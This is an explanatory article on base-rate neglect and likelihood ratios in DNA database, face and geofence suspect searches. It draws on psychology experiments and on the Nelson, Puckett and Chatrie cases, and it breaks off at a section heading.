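# Base-rate neglect in algorithmic suspect searches, and how AI should report the weight of a match

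## How a match should change the odds that someone is the offender

When police have a crime but no suspect, they can use an algorithmic suspect search, in which a computer searches stored data about many people for anyone who fits the traces of the crime. A match might be a phone that was nearby or a face that resembles the one on the footage. Someone then has to judge how likely it is that the matched person is the offender. A well-known mistake here is base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to how many people could have been the offender before the match came in, which can make a 1% chance of guilt look like near certainty.

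Under a geofence warrant, a court orders a company to disclose which devices were inside a defined area during a set period. The police draw the area around the crime scene, then identify the devices' owners. In a face search, software compares an image from the crime with a gallery of stored face images, such as booking photographs. It gives each a similarity score, which is its measure of how alike the two images are, and returns the images with the highest scores. In a DNA database search, a laboratory compares the set of genetic markers in a trace, called its profile, with the profiles that the authorities hold on file, and a match gives the police a name.

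Suppose that detectives already suspect the victim's business partner, who owed the victim money and has lied about where he was that night, and his DNA matches the blood on the window frame. Now suppose that they have no suspect, run the blood's DNA profile through a database, and get the name of a plumber from the other side of the city whom nobody had connected with the case. The laboratory result is the same in both cases, but detectives already had a good deal of evidence against the partner before the test, while all they had on the plumber was that he was one of the many people who could have been there. The plumber is a search-generated suspect, meaning a person who came under suspicion only because a search of many people's data returned them.

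### The arithmetic

The pool is everyone who, before the match is considered, could have left the trace or committed the crime. A base rate is how common something is in a population. Here it is the offender's share of the pool, so if one person in a pool of a million is the offender, the base rate is one in a million. Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds are the odds that a person is the offender before considering a given piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it.

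The likelihood ratio, or LR, is how many times more probable the evidence is if one stated proposition is true than if its rival is true. The propositions here are that this person is the offender and that this person is innocent. Bayes' rule, a theorem of elementary probability, connects these quantities:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR

With H for "this person is the offender", E for the match, and the upright bar read as "given", the same rule is

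P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

If the offender is one of 1,000,000 equally suspect people, the prior odds that any one of them is the offender are 1 to 999,999. If the offender always matches and an innocent person matches with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the likelihood ratio for a match is 1 divided by 1/10,000, which is 10,000. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 10,000 to 999,999, or about 1 to 100, so the probability that a person who matches is the offender is about 1%.

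Counting the people who match gives the same answer. Of the million people, one is the offender, who matches. The other 999,999 are innocent, but one in 10,000 of them also matches, or about 100 people. So about 101 people in the pool match, and the only thing known about the plumber is that he is one of them.

The result is very different for the business partner. Suppose the detectives put the probability that he is the offender at 10% before the test, which is odds of 1 to 9. The LR is still 10,000, so the posterior odds are about 1,111 to 1 and the probability rises to 99.9%.

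For simplicity, the example assumes that whoever left the trace is the offender and that the laboratory made no mistake. It also ignores how the size of the pool changes when the search rules people out.

### The prosecutor's fallacy and its opposite

The prosecutor's fallacy is mistaking the probability of a match given innocence for the probability of innocence given a match. In the example, an innocent person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching. A prosecutor who commits the fallacy concludes that the plumber has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being innocent, and tells the jury that his guilt is 99.99% certain. But 99.99% is the chance that an innocent person would not match, which doesn't depend on how many innocent people there were.

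Thompson and Schumann (1987) named the prosecutor's fallacy in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*. An experienced deputy district attorney had insisted to one of them that the probability of guilt is one minus the frequency of the matching characteristic, which gives 90% for a blood type that 10% of people have. They replied with the example of a man who owns a briefcase. If all lawyers and 10% of the general population own one, the attorney's method makes the man 90% likely to be a lawyer. That is wrong, because non-lawyers so outnumber lawyers that most briefcases probably belong to non-lawyers. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) points out that defence attorneys have also used the fallacy, despite its name, to argue for innocence.

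The harm the fallacy does depends on the prior. With the 10% blood type and a prior probability of guilt of 50%, Bayes' rule gives 90.9%, which is close to the attorney's 90%. At a prior of 20% the correct figure is 71%. At a prior of 80% it is 98%, so the fallacy favours the defence. Thompson and Schumann added that for characteristics rarer than about 1%, the fallacious answer and the correct one may be indistinguishable in practice. That is fair for people like the business partner, and their examples all concern someone the police had a reason to suspect. It is wrong for the plumber. His matching characteristic is a hundred times rarer than 1%, but the fallacious answer is 99.99% and the correct one is 1%.

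The defence attorney's fallacy is to treat a match as irrelevant because many other people would match as well. The plumber's lawyer could correctly tell the court that about 100 innocent people share his profile, but would commit the fallacy by concluding that the match proves nothing. The match raises the chance that the plumber is the offender from one in a million to about one in a hundred, and a modest amount of further evidence could now make him a serious suspect. Thompson and Schumann first heard this argument from a defence attorney, and thought that several appellate judges had been persuaded by it too.

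### What people do with base rates in experiments

Kahneman and Tversky (1973) ran the best-known test of base-rate neglect, in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They told 85 volunteers that five short personality sketches had been drawn at random from a set psychologists had written about 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and asked for the probability that each man described was an engineer. Another 86 people read the same sketches but were told that the set covered 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Each sketch has the same LR for both groups, so Bayes' rule gives the ratio between the two groups' odds even though nobody knows the LR. Swapping the proportions should multiply the odds by 7/3 divided by 3/7, or 5.44. If the first group put a sketch at 50%, the second should have put it at about 84%. The average answers were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

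The volunteers knew how to use a base rate. When the experimenters asked about a man without describing him, people correctly answered 30% or 70%, the proportion their group had been given. Kahneman and Tversky also wrote a deliberately uninformative sketch of Dick, who was 30, married, able and well liked by his colleagues. Both groups put Dick at 50%, so an irrelevant description was enough to make them ignore the proportions. Later experiments with uninformative sketches gave mixed results. In a review of the research, *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) mention one experiment in which people relied on the base rate alone, and say that in most of the experiments people gave it less weight but did not ignore it.

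The taxicab problem, which the same review sets out, is closer to a criminal case. In a city where 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness identifies it as Blue. When the court tests the witness under the same conditions, the witness names either colour correctly 80% of the time. The prior odds that the cab was Blue are 15 to 85 and the LR is 80/20, or 4, so the posterior odds are 12 to 17. The probability that the cab was Blue is therefore 41%, which means it was more likely Green. Across several versions of the problem, the median and most common answers were both 80%, the accuracy of the witness. When the experimenters left the witness out, almost everyone gave the base rate of 15%.

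Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, gave the problem with the colours swapped to applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Such questions were part of their entrance exams, so they presumably did their best. Of those who were given it, 36% answered 80%, and only about 10% came close to 41%. Bar-Hillel argued that people leave out the base rate because they think it is irrelevant, and an experiment by Lyon and Slovic supports this. They asked people to choose among reasoned statements, one of which correctly explained that both the witness and the proportion of cabs mattered. Half chose the statement that only the witness mattered.

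Doctors do not seem to be much better at this. Tversky and Kahneman describe a question that Casscells and colleagues put to 60 students and physicians at Harvard Medical School. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test for it is positive in 5% of healthy people. What is the chance that someone with a positive result is ill? Almost half said 95%, and 11 gave the correct answer, about 2%. This problem resembles a suspect search more than the others do, because the condition is rare and nothing else is known about the person.

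In Thompson and Schumann's first experiment on forensic matches, 144 undergraduates read about a man in a ski mask who robbed a liquor store. Police stopped a suspect nearby who fit the clerk's description, and found the mask and the money in a trash can close to him. Based on this evidence, the students put the probability of his guilt at 25% on average. They then read that his hair was indistinguishable from a hair found inside the mask. In one version, the expert testified that there was "only a two percent chance" of this if the suspect were innocent. In the other, the expert said that 2% of people have hair that would be indistinguishable from the sample, or about 20,000 people in a city of a million.

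Of the students who read the "if he were innocent" wording, 22% answered exactly 98%, which is the prosecutor's fallacy, compared with 4% of those who read the count of people. The count also seemed to make students more likely to give the match no weight (17% against 8%), though that difference was only marginally significant. On average, both groups were too cautious. The mean answer was 63%, while applying Bayes' rule to each student's starting estimate would have given a mean of 93%.

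In the second experiment, 73 students read about a detective who thought a man was 10% likely to be a murderer. The detective then learned that the man shared the killer's blood type, which is found in one person in 100. The students read an argument for each fallacy. Of the students, 69% accepted the defence argument, 29% accepted the prosecution argument, and only 22% recognised that both were wrong. The detective's estimate should have risen to 92%, but the students' average answer was 28%.

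So people can give a match too little weight as well as too much. Even someone who gives it too little can greatly overestimate the chance that a suspect found by a search is the offender, if they start from an ordinary suspicion of 10% when the prior is one in a million. For the plumber, an answer of 28% would be about 28 times too high. None of these students had to judge a person with so small a prior, though, so we can only guess how they would have done. Thompson and Schumann thought underuse was the more common failing but the prosecutor's fallacy was the greater danger in court, because a jury that ignores a statistic is no worse off than one that never heard it.

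### Koehler's objection

Koehler (1996) reviewed the literature in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* and concluded that people almost always use base rates to some degree, depending on the task. The research, including the studies of the lawyer-engineer problem, did not support the textbook view of the 1990s that people routinely ignore base rates. People use them more when they have learned them from experience, when they can think of them as frequencies, and when the base rates are reliable and more informative than the evidence about the individual. Koehler also objected to how the studies judged whether an answer was correct. Few real decisions fit the narrow form of the laboratory problems, real base rates are often ambiguous or unstable, and an experimenter who applies Bayes' rule mechanically may count a sensible answer as an error.

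Much of this has held up. In *Presentation and Content*, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) had already retested the lawyer and engineer problem, and treated the use of base rates as a matter of degree that depends on how people picture the problem. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), a published comment on Koehler's article, called the critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended both laboratory experiments and Bayes' rule as a standard. Koehler's reply, *Issues for the next generation of base rate research* (put online in 2010), says the commentators agreed that simple conclusions about a general fallacy are not appropriate.

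Newer experiments suggest why the old ones seemed to conflict. Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use Statistics*, gave different people the same numbers in one of two forms, a problem about coloured balls from two urns or the taxicab problem. In both, the base rate was 25%, the evidence was right 80% of the time, and the correct answer was 57%. For the urns, the average answer was close to correct, at 52%, but individual answers clustered at 25%, 50% and 80%. Most people had used only one of the two numbers, and very few had combined them. For the taxicabs, many more people answered at or around 80%.

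Small changes in wording moved people from answering with the base rate to answering with the 80%. In one version of the urn problem, Bordalo and colleagues named each urn after its main colour and gave the 80% as how often a marble "matched" its urn. The ratio of people who answered with the 80% to people who answered with the base rate was 0.8 in the plain version and 2.2 in the "matched" version. Stronger evidence had a similar effect. When the experimenters held the base rate at 15% and raised the accuracy of the evidence from 70% to 90%, the share of people who answered with the accuracy figure alone rose from 15.5% to 22.8%, but the share who answered near the correct value did not rise.

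Koehler was right that people don't always neglect base rates. But most of the conditions under which Koehler says people use them are missing when a detective reads a search result. The detective has no experience of the pool, its size is an estimate, and the evidence about the individual seems much more informative than the base rate. The result is also labelled a match. A report can at least give the figures as counts of people, which helps readers use the base rate.

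### "Was there" and "looks like him"

A likelihood ratio (LR) divides the probability of the evidence if the suspect is guilty by its probability if the suspect is innocent. The first probability is easy to see, and in phone-location and face searches it is often close to 1. If the suspect broke the window, their phone was at the house, provided they carried it. If the suspect is the person on the footage, they will look like that person. The second probability is easier to overlook because it depends on how often the same evidence turns up for innocent people who are out of sight, such as the delivery driver, the neighbours and the passengers on the night bus, or strangers with a similar jaw whose photographs nobody has looked at.

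Kahneman and Tversky argued that people judge probability by resemblance. They showed 114 graduate students of psychology a sketch of Tom W., who was orderly, fond of science fiction and not much interested in other people, and asked which subject he was likely to be studying. The students' ranking of the subjects had a correlation of 0.97 with another group's ranking of how much he resembled a typical student in each, and −0.65 with the estimated sizes of the subjects. More than 95% thought he was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, a field that people estimated to be about three times as large. The students had little faith in the kind of personality test the sketch came from, but their doubts did not make them rely on the base rate. A warning about blurry footage may not do so either.

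The size of a pool is also easy to neglect because it doesn't suggest a cause. Tversky and Kahneman found that a base rate has more influence when it does. If people are told that Green cabs are involved in 85% of cab accidents, and that the two companies are the same size, they infer that Green drivers are reckless, and the median answer falls from 80% to 60%. If they are told only that 85% of cabs are Green, they see no reason why that should bear on this cab. Similarly, a pool of a million people gives them no reason to think the plumber in particular is innocent. Bar-Hillel found that the type of evidence matters as well. When the witness was replaced by a report that the cab had an intercom, which 80% of cabs of one colour and 20% of the other carried, the median answer was 48%. A search that returns a name and a photograph is more like the witness, because it picks out an individual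 rather than a member of a class.

*The Plausible and the Possible* (Ball, 2018) argues that courts make the same mistake. Ball imagines a town where 1% of people carry concealed guns. A certain bulge in the clothing shows on 99% of those who carry one and 10% of those who do not, so 9.1% of people with the bulge have a gun. Ball says that when the US Supreme Court reviews whether police had reasonable suspicion to stop someone, it asks only whether what the officer saw was consistent with crime, a test the bulge would easily pass. Almost anything can be consistent with crime. For example, in *United States v. Arvizu*, the signs of drug trafficking included children waving from the back of a minivan.

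People use the probability that an innocent person would match when they are told it. Thompson and Schumann describe experiments by Beyth-Marom and Fischhoff, who asked people to judge whether a man was a professor or a business executive, given that he belonged to the Bears Club. Most people wanted to know the percentage of professors who were members, but only half were interested in the percentage of executives, though the two matter equally. When the experimenters supplied both percentages, most people considered both and adjusted their estimates in the right direction.

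## Counting who could have left the trace, and allowing for the search

The probability that an innocent person would match depends on what the analyst takes the person to be innocent of. If the plumber identified through the DNA database never touched the window frame, his profile had a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching the blood on it. But he may have cut his hand there a month earlier while mending a radiator, and someone else broke in. He would be just as innocent of the break-in, but his profile would be certain to match.

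### From a matching record to a guilty person

A search shows only that a record matches. Proving guilt also requires showing that the person on the record is the source of the trace, was at the scene when the crime happened, and committed the crime. Any of these claims can be false even when the ones before it are true. A person's blood or phone can get into a house on somebody else's coat or in somebody else's bag, and most people who were near a crime had nothing to do with it.

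An LR changes when the propositions it compares do. The laboratory's 10,000 compares "the plumber left this blood" with "an unrelated person left it". To get an LR for "the plumber broke in", the analyst needs two more probabilities: r, the probability that he left the blood if he did break in, and q, the probability that he left it if he didn't. If he left the blood he is certain to match, and if he didn't he matches with the match probability p, so

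LR for the break-in = [r + (1 − r)p] / [q + (1 − q)p]

Suppose r is 90% and, because of the radiator job, q is 1%. The LR for the break-in is then about 89, although the LR for being the source is 10,000. A better DNA test would barely raise the LR for the break-in. If the match probability were one in a trillion, the LR for being the source would be a trillion and the LR for the break-in would be 90. The LR for the break-in can't exceed r/q, however rare the profile is, and q depends on how often tradesmen bleed on their customers' window frames, which DNA laboratories don't measure.

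Dennis Nelson's whole defence rested on this gap in the murder trial that led to the California Supreme Court's *People v. Nelson* (2008). A database search had matched him to semen from the victim, a student who was raped and drowned in 1976. The prosecution told the jury that the profile would occur in about one person in 930 sextillion (93 followed by 22 zeros). Nelson's lawyers said that he had consensual sex with her on the weekend before she disappeared, and that someone else killed her. Nelson would match on either side's account, so the DNA figure could not help the jury choose between them.

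### Who belongs in the pool

Once the proposition is clear, the prior odds depend on how many other people it could be true of. In *The Opportunity Prior*, Fenton, Lagnado and colleagues (2019) proposed counting them from facts about place and time. Their method starts with an area and a period within which the crime certainly took place. The analyst then extends both just far enough to include the place and time closest to the crime at which the suspect is known to have been. If n people, including the suspect, were inside this extended scene, each has a prior probability of 1/n.

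For example, suppose someone stabbed a shopkeeper between 3:00 and 3:20, and a camera shows the suspect 400 metres away at 3:25. The extended scene is everywhere within 400 metres of the shop from 3:00 to 3:25. If about 2,000 people were there, the prior is 1 in 2,000. The method is meant for crimes that certainly happened and had one offender and one victim.

It works less well for a search-generated suspect, because nobody was keeping track of him. If all anyone knows is that the plumber was at home on the other side of the city that evening, the extended scene covers most of the city and his prior is about one in a million, which seems right. But if the only sign that he was closer is the phone record the search returned, the analyst can use that record to set the prior or as evidence, but not both.

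Dennis Lindley and others suggested counting everyone who had the chance to commit the crime, N people in all, and giving each a prior probability of guilt of 1/N. *Prior Probability and the Presumption of Innocence*, a talk abstract from the University of Cambridge, lists two objections. N varies from case to case, so defendants would start their trials with different odds, although a fair trial requires equal treatment. Courts will also seldom know enough about what might have happened to fix N reliably. The speaker concluded that the prior has to rest at least partly on legal norms. Van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues, in *Evaluating Methods for Setting a Prior Probability of Guilt*, used a computer simulation to compare a prior based on the population, one based on opportunity and one that represents a legal norm. Bozza, Taroni and Aitken (2026), in *In Defence of Subjectivity*, answered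 a similar worry by arguing that a lack of frequency data can be overcome, since a probability describes what the decision-maker knows.

The objection about equal treatment has some force at a trial, but much less in an investigation. Detectives deciding whether to look further at someone need to know whether 2,000 people or a million had the opportunity, and a uniform legal prior would hide that. The uncertainty about N is harder to remove. The National Academies' *Statistical Issues*, a chapter of the US National Research Council's 1996 report on DNA evidence, recommends giving the posterior for a range of priors if anyone uses Bayes' rule in court. An analyst can do the same for a range of pool sizes, regardless of who chooses among them.

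Part of the uncertainty comes from the reference-class problem. Any person belongs to many groups, the relevant frequency differs between them, and the data do not settle which group to use. The 1996 chapter notes that there is no agreement on whether the relevant population is everyone or only young males, or whether it is local or national. *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence* (Donnelly and Friedman, 1999) gives the example of a rape by a stranger. A man who lives within five miles is a more likely culprit than a man 300 miles away, who is more likely than a man on the other side of the world, though even that man could have done it. Any boundary is therefore wrong if it treats everyone inside it as equally likely and rules out everyone outside it.

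The analyst can avoid a hard boundary by weighting people according to how likely they are to be the source. If 100,000 people live nearby, and each of the five million people further off is a hundredth as likely to be the source as someone nearby, the pool is equivalent to 150,000 nearby people. The weights are guesses, but they are easier to argue about than the position of a boundary, which is also a guess.

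The match probability also depends on the reference class. In Nelson's case, the figure of one in 930 sextillion was for Hispanics. It was one in 950 sextillion for African-Americans and one in 130 septillion for Caucasians. The largest and smallest probabilities differ by a factor of about 140. That did not matter in his case, but it could decide one with a degraded sample and a match probability of one in 10,000. All of these figures are for unrelated people, and a brother is much more likely to match.

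The searched data may leave out most of the people in even a well-chosen pool. Coverage is the probability that the true offender is in the searched data. If the pool holds a million equally likely people and the database holds 100,000 of them, coverage is 10%, and before the search the odds are 9 to 1 that the offender is not in the database. A database of convicted offenders probably has better coverage than a random sample of the same size, because people with convictions are more likely than others to offend. Geofence data leave out anyone who carried no phone, or whose phone was not reporting its location to the company.

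### What a single hit is worth

Suppose that N people could have left the trace and that each is equally likely to have done so. The police search the records of n of them, and exactly one matches, the plumber's. The true source always matches, and anyone else matches with probability p, independently of the others. The source must be one of the following:

- **The plumber.** The prior probability is 1/N. He is certain to match, and the probability that none of the other n − 1 people match is (1 − p)^(n−1).
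- **Someone else in the database.** This is impossible, because that person would have matched as well.
- **One of the N − n people whose records nobody searched.** The prior probability is (N − n)/N. The plumber matches by chance, with probability p, and the probability that none of the other n − 1 people match is again (1 − p)^(n−1).

Multiplying each prior by the probability of the search result, and cancelling what the products share, leaves odds of 1 to (N − n)p that the plumber is the source. As a probability,

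P(plumber is the source | exactly one hit) = 1 / (1 + (N − n)p)

If the pool (N) is 1,000,000 people, the database (n) holds 100,000 of them and the match probability (p) is 1 in 1,000,000, then (N − n)p is 0.9. This is the expected number of unsearched people who share the profile by chance. The probability that the plumber left the trace is then 1/1.9, or about 53%.

There is another figure that people often give for such a search, np, which is the match probability multiplied by the size of the database. Here np is 0.1. It is approximately the probability that a database containing only innocent people would produce at least one hit. It takes for granted that the source isn't in the database, so reading it as a 10% chance that the plumber is innocent would be the prosecutor's fallacy again. His actual chance of being innocent is 47%. The two figures behave quite differently as the database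 grows:

| Records searched, from a pool of 1,000,000 | Probability that the one person who matches is the source | Probability that a database of innocent people would give a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.0001% |
| 100,000 | 53% | 9.5% |
| 500,000 | 67% | 39% |
| 900,000 | 91% | 59% |

A larger database makes a chance match more likely, but it also leaves fewer people outside it who could be the source. When only one person matches, the second effect is the one that matters in weighing the match.

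Some of the formula's assumptions are easy to relax. If each person in the database is five times as likely to be the source as each person outside it, coverage rises from 10% to 36%, and the plumber's probability rises from 53% to 5/5.9, or 85%. If k people in the database match, each has a probability of 1/(k + (N − n)p) of being the source. With the earlier match probability of 1 in 10,000, a search of 100,000 people would produce about ten hits by chance, on average. If there were ten hits, each person's probability would be 1/(10 + 90), or 1%, the same as the plumber's before anyone allowed for the search. If the computer stops at the first hit, n includes only the records compared so far, and everyone else on file counts as unsearched.

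Errors have a larger effect. Suppose each comparison also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a false match through a mix-up or contamination. The plumber's probability then drops from 53% to 9%. The slides of *Interpretation of DNA evidence as a paradigm for speaker recognition* point out that only errors that result in a match count, but these may be so much more probable than a coincidence that the match probability hardly matters. Donnelly and Friedman argue that such errors are less likely in a database search than in many ordinary cases, because laboratories profile the crime sample and the suspect at different times and often in different places. Testing a fresh sample from the suspect will catch many of the remaining errors, and Nelson's investigators took one before they charged him.

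### The dispute over cold hits

A cold hit is a match that gives the police a suspect when they had none. Statisticians disagreed for years about whether it is weaker evidence than the same match with someone the police already suspected.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, twice recommended caution. Its 1992 report said that the laboratory should use the markers from the search only to find a suspect, then test different markers and tell the jury only about those. Suppose the chance of matching on the first set is one in ten million and on the second set one in a million. The chance of matching on both is one in ten trillion, but the jury would hear one in a million. In *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search*, Balding and Donnelly (1996) objected that a degraded sample may have no markers to spare,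 so strong evidence might never reach a court.

The 1996 report dropped that rule and recommended multiplying the match probability by the number of people in the database. It compared a database search to tossing 20 coins. All 20 will land heads about once in a million attempts, so if that happens on the first attempt, there is reason to suspect the coins. If someone repeats the experiment enough times, it is bound to happen and proves nothing. Similarly, according to the National Academies chapter, a chance match becomes more likely as the number of profiles grows.

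Anders Stockmarr, a statistician, reached a similar answer with likelihood ratios. He compared "the source is someone in the database" with "the source is not in the database", which gives a single hit an LR of 1/(np). In the example this is 10, compared with a million for a match with an ordinary suspect. He chose these propositions because a hypothesis that names the person the search found would look made up to fit the data. In the example, nothing pointed to the plumber until the search picked him out.

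Balding and Donnelly thought this was the wrong question. The court is trying the plumber, and the evidence against him is that he matches and the others do not. If he isn't the source, his match is as improbable as it would have been without the search. Eliminating the others makes it slightly more likely that he is the source. Donnelly and Friedman answered the complaint that nobody suspected the plumber beforehand. They said that everyone who hasn't been ruled out is a possible source, and that the plumber is one with a very low prior.

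They and Balding had several examples that seem to me hard to answer.

 

If a database held everyone on earth and exactly one person in it matched, that person would have to be the source, yet multiplying by the size of the database would make the match worthless. Or the police might already suspect someone, find that he matches, and then search a database for other matches. If they found none, a defence lawyer could use the 1996 rule to claim that the case against his client had become much weaker.

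Stockmarr's ratio can fall below 1. With a match probability of 1 in 10,000 and 100,000 people in the database, it is 0.1. About ten matches would be expected by chance alone, so a single hit lowers the probability that the source is in the database at all from 10% to about 1%. But the same hit raises the probability that the plumber is the source from one in a million to about 1%, so he would be wrong to cite the ratio as evidence that the match helps to clear him.

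Donnelly and Friedman also corrected the coin analogy. Suppose someone drops one biased coin into a piggy bank, and a tester takes out a handful and tosses each coin 20 times. One coin lands heads every time and the rest behave normally. If anything, the other coins' normal results make it a little more likely that this coin is the biased one.

The two sides agree on the probability that the plumber is the source. In the running example, Stockmarr's LR is 10 and the prior odds that the source is in the database are 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are 10 to 9. Balding and Donnelly's LR is about 1.11 million, slightly more than the million for an ordinary suspect, and the plumber's prior odds are 1 to 999,999, so the posterior odds are again 10 to 9, or a probability of 53%. *The Evidential Value in the DNA Database Search Controversy* (2003) therefore recommends looking at posterior odds instead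 of arguing about the LR. *Forensic identification* (2012), a paper on the mathematics of such problems, attributes much of the confusion to people mixing up questions about the suspect, the database and how well searches work in general.

Combining one side's LR with the other side's prior gives a badly wrong answer. An analyst who cuts the LR to 10 because of the search, and then applies it to the plumber's prior of one in a million, accounts for the size of the population twice and gets 1 in 100,000. An analyst who applies the full LR of a million to the 1 to 9 odds for the whole database barely accounts for the population's size and gets odds of over 100,000 to 1.

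So Balding and Donnelly are right about the evidence against the person who matched. A report that gives an LR for that person should not divide it by the size of the database. The National Research Council was right that larger searches produce more chance hits, and np is useful to a police force that wants to know how many false leads to expect. When Kaye (2008) discussed the dispute in *Rounding Up the Usual Suspects*, the US national database held more than five million profiles. A profile shared by one person in a million would match about five of them by chance. Balding and Donnelly also accepted the intuition behind the cautious view, which is that a suspect found through a database may be less likely to be guilty because there may be little or no other evidence against him.

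### Nelson and Puckett

The search that found Nelson covered about 184,000 offenders. He argued that the one-in-930-sextillion figure was misleading because the police had compared the crime sample with thousands of people to find him. The California Supreme Court disagreed. Following *Jenkins*, a 2005 decision from the District of Columbia, it held that the experts were disputing which question mattered, not the arithmetic, and that relevance was for judges to decide. It quoted a treatise's remark that "the database is not on trial. Only the defendant is," and held that the rarity of the profile was relevant however the police had found him.

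In Nelson's case the choice of statistic made no difference, because multiplying by 184,000 still leaves a chance of about one in five billion billion. He also differed somewhat from the plumber, because in 1976 a witness had given the police his car's licence number and detectives had interviewed him.

The court's reasoning is weaker for more common profiles. It said the jury can learn from a profile's rarity "how likely it is that someone other than defendant was the source", but that likelihood also depends on the size of the pool and on the other evidence. In a footnote, the court allowed that np might be worth telling a jury if the database were large enough and the odds shorter. The court has since reaffirmed its main ruling, according to Midpage's summary of a later case, *People v. Turner*.

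The trial of John Puckett, which had ended four months before the *Nelson* decision, was such a case. *The Rule of Probabilities*, by Ayres and Barry Nalebuff, recounts the 1972 murder of Diana Sylvester, a 22-year-old nurse in San Francisco. The sperm samples had deteriorated so badly that an analyst got usable results at only five and a half of the places she tested on the genome. According to Prison Legal News' *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated DNA "Match" Statistics*, the search covered 338,000 offenders and the match probability was 1 in 1.1 million. There was no other physical evidence, according to an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, though Puckett had a history of rape. He said the DNA was someone else's.

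At the trial, the prosecutor put the probability of a coincidental match at 1 in 1.1 million. The Daily Journal's *Guilt by the Numbers* reports that the judge excluded the defence's figure of 1 in 3. The jurors asked how Puckett had become a suspect, and nobody told them. They convicted him of first-degree murder.

The 1 in 3 figure is np, which is 338,000 divided by 1.1 million, or 0.31. Strictly, that is the expected number of chance hits, and the probability of at least one is about 26%. Press reports described the 1 in 3 as the probability that the search had hit on an innocent person, which is the prosecutor's fallacy in the defence's favour. Neither 1 in 3 nor 1 in 1.1 million was the probability that Puckett was the source.

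The probability that Puckett left the DNA depends on how many men could have left it. The formula gives 52% if the pool was a million equally likely men and few of the other offenders on file were adults near San Francisco in 1972, so that ruling them out changed little. With a pool of three million, it gives 27%. If Puckett's record made him ten times as likely as the average man in the pool of a million, it gives 92%. These pools are only illustrations, but they show how much the probability can change while the 1 in 1.1 million figure stays the same. Ayres and Nalebuff argue that juries should hear this "source probability", and complain that experts give them only its components.

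### Searches that miss people, and searches that always return someone

So far the true source has always matched if the search included them. Real searches miss people, because a sample is degraded or a photograph is old. If the source matches with probability s, someone else in the database might be the source after all. For a small match probability, the odds that the plumber is the source become

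s to p × [(N − n) + (1 − s)(n − 1)]

The extra term counts the people the search checked but may have missed. If s is 80%, the plumber's probability falls from 53% to about 47%. Balding and Donnelly showed that missed matches reduce the benefit of eliminating other people but do not reverse it, as long as a non-match still makes someone less likely to be the source.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses a similar formula to argue that both sides of the cold-hit dispute were right, in different settings. Full DNA profiles produce so few false matches that the LR outweighs even a prior of one in a million. A surveillance system that screens a whole population on many attributes can produce so many false matches that most of the people it flags are innocent. This warning is sound, but it doesn't vindicate Stockmarr, because screening more people lowers the prior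 in the formula and leaves the LR unchanged.

Unlike a DNA search, which returns no name when nobody matches, a face search usually returns a ranked list however poor the best match is. In a gallery of 100,000 innocent people, someone will still rank first, and that person will typically look more like the offender than all but about one in 100,000 of the population. The fact that the search returned a name is therefore not evidence in itself, and any evidence has to come from how good the match is.

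Another 2012 paper, *Forensic Identification* (2012), on searches for relatives of the source, gives a formula that works for such lists. Each person k in the database has a prior probability π_k and an LR of their own, and π_0 is the prior probability that the person sought isn't in the database, which is one minus the coverage. Then

P(k is the source | all the results) = π_k LR_k / (π_0 + sum of π_j LR_j over everyone in the database)

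With a DNA match, one person has a likelihood ratio of 1/p and everyone else has 0, so the formula reduces to the one for a single hit.

Suppose the pool is a million equally likely people, 100,000 of whom are in the gallery. Suppose someone has also managed to turn the similarity scores into LRs, which is difficult. The top three candidates have LRs of 50,000, 20,000 and 10,000, and the LRs of everyone else in the gallery add up to 20,000. The top candidate's probability is then 5%, the next two have 2% and 1%, and the others in the gallery have 2% between them. The remaining 90% is spread across people whose photographs the police do not have.

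The search left that 90% unchanged. With equal priors, the results raise the probability that the offender is in the gallery only if the average LR across the whole gallery is above 1, and here it is exactly 1. The top candidate's probability depends on the gallery's coverage as well as the scores. If the police knew that the offender was in the gallery, the same scores would give the top candidate a probability of 50%.

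## Weighing a phone's presence near a crime

A geofence search also returns a list that may not include the offender. The best-documented search followed a robbery on 20 May 2019, when a man with a gun took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Security footage showed him coming from the corner of the church next door, apparently with a phone at his ear. Detectives soon investigated and cleared two men. A former partner had named one of them. The other wore a traffic vest, as the robber had, and drove the same model of blue Buick that the robber may have left in. Three weeks after the robbery, with no leads left, a detective obtained a geofence warrant for data held by Google, which led the police to Okello Chatrie.

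### From 19 devices to three names

Google's Location History service recorded the position of a user's phone about every two minutes once the user had switched it on. In 2018 Google consulted the US Justice Department and settled on a three-step procedure for geofence warrants. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *United States of America v. Okello T. Chatrie* (2022) describes the procedure and how the detective used it:

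1. Google searches everyone's Location History for positions inside the area during the set period, and gives the police those positions without names. The detective's area was a circle with a radius of 150 metres, which took in the credit union and the church, and his period was 4:20 to 5:20 p.m. Google returned 19 users, with 210 recorded positions between them.
2. The police choose the devices that interest them, and Google adds their movements outside the area and over a longer time. The detective chose nine and received two hours of movements for each.
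3. The police choose again, and Google identifies the account holders. The detective chose three, and Chatrie was one of them.

The detective first asked for the names and extra movements of all 19 users, and narrowed his request only after Google objected. The District Court found no sign that he explained to Google why he picked those nine users, or those three.

Anyone weighing the result needs to know about the 19. A reader who sees only three names may start by giving each a one in three chance of being the robber, then raise that chance for the man whose movements fit the robbery. But the detective presumably chose the three because their movements seemed to fit, so this reader would be counting the same evidence twice.

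### The chance that one of the 19 was the robber's

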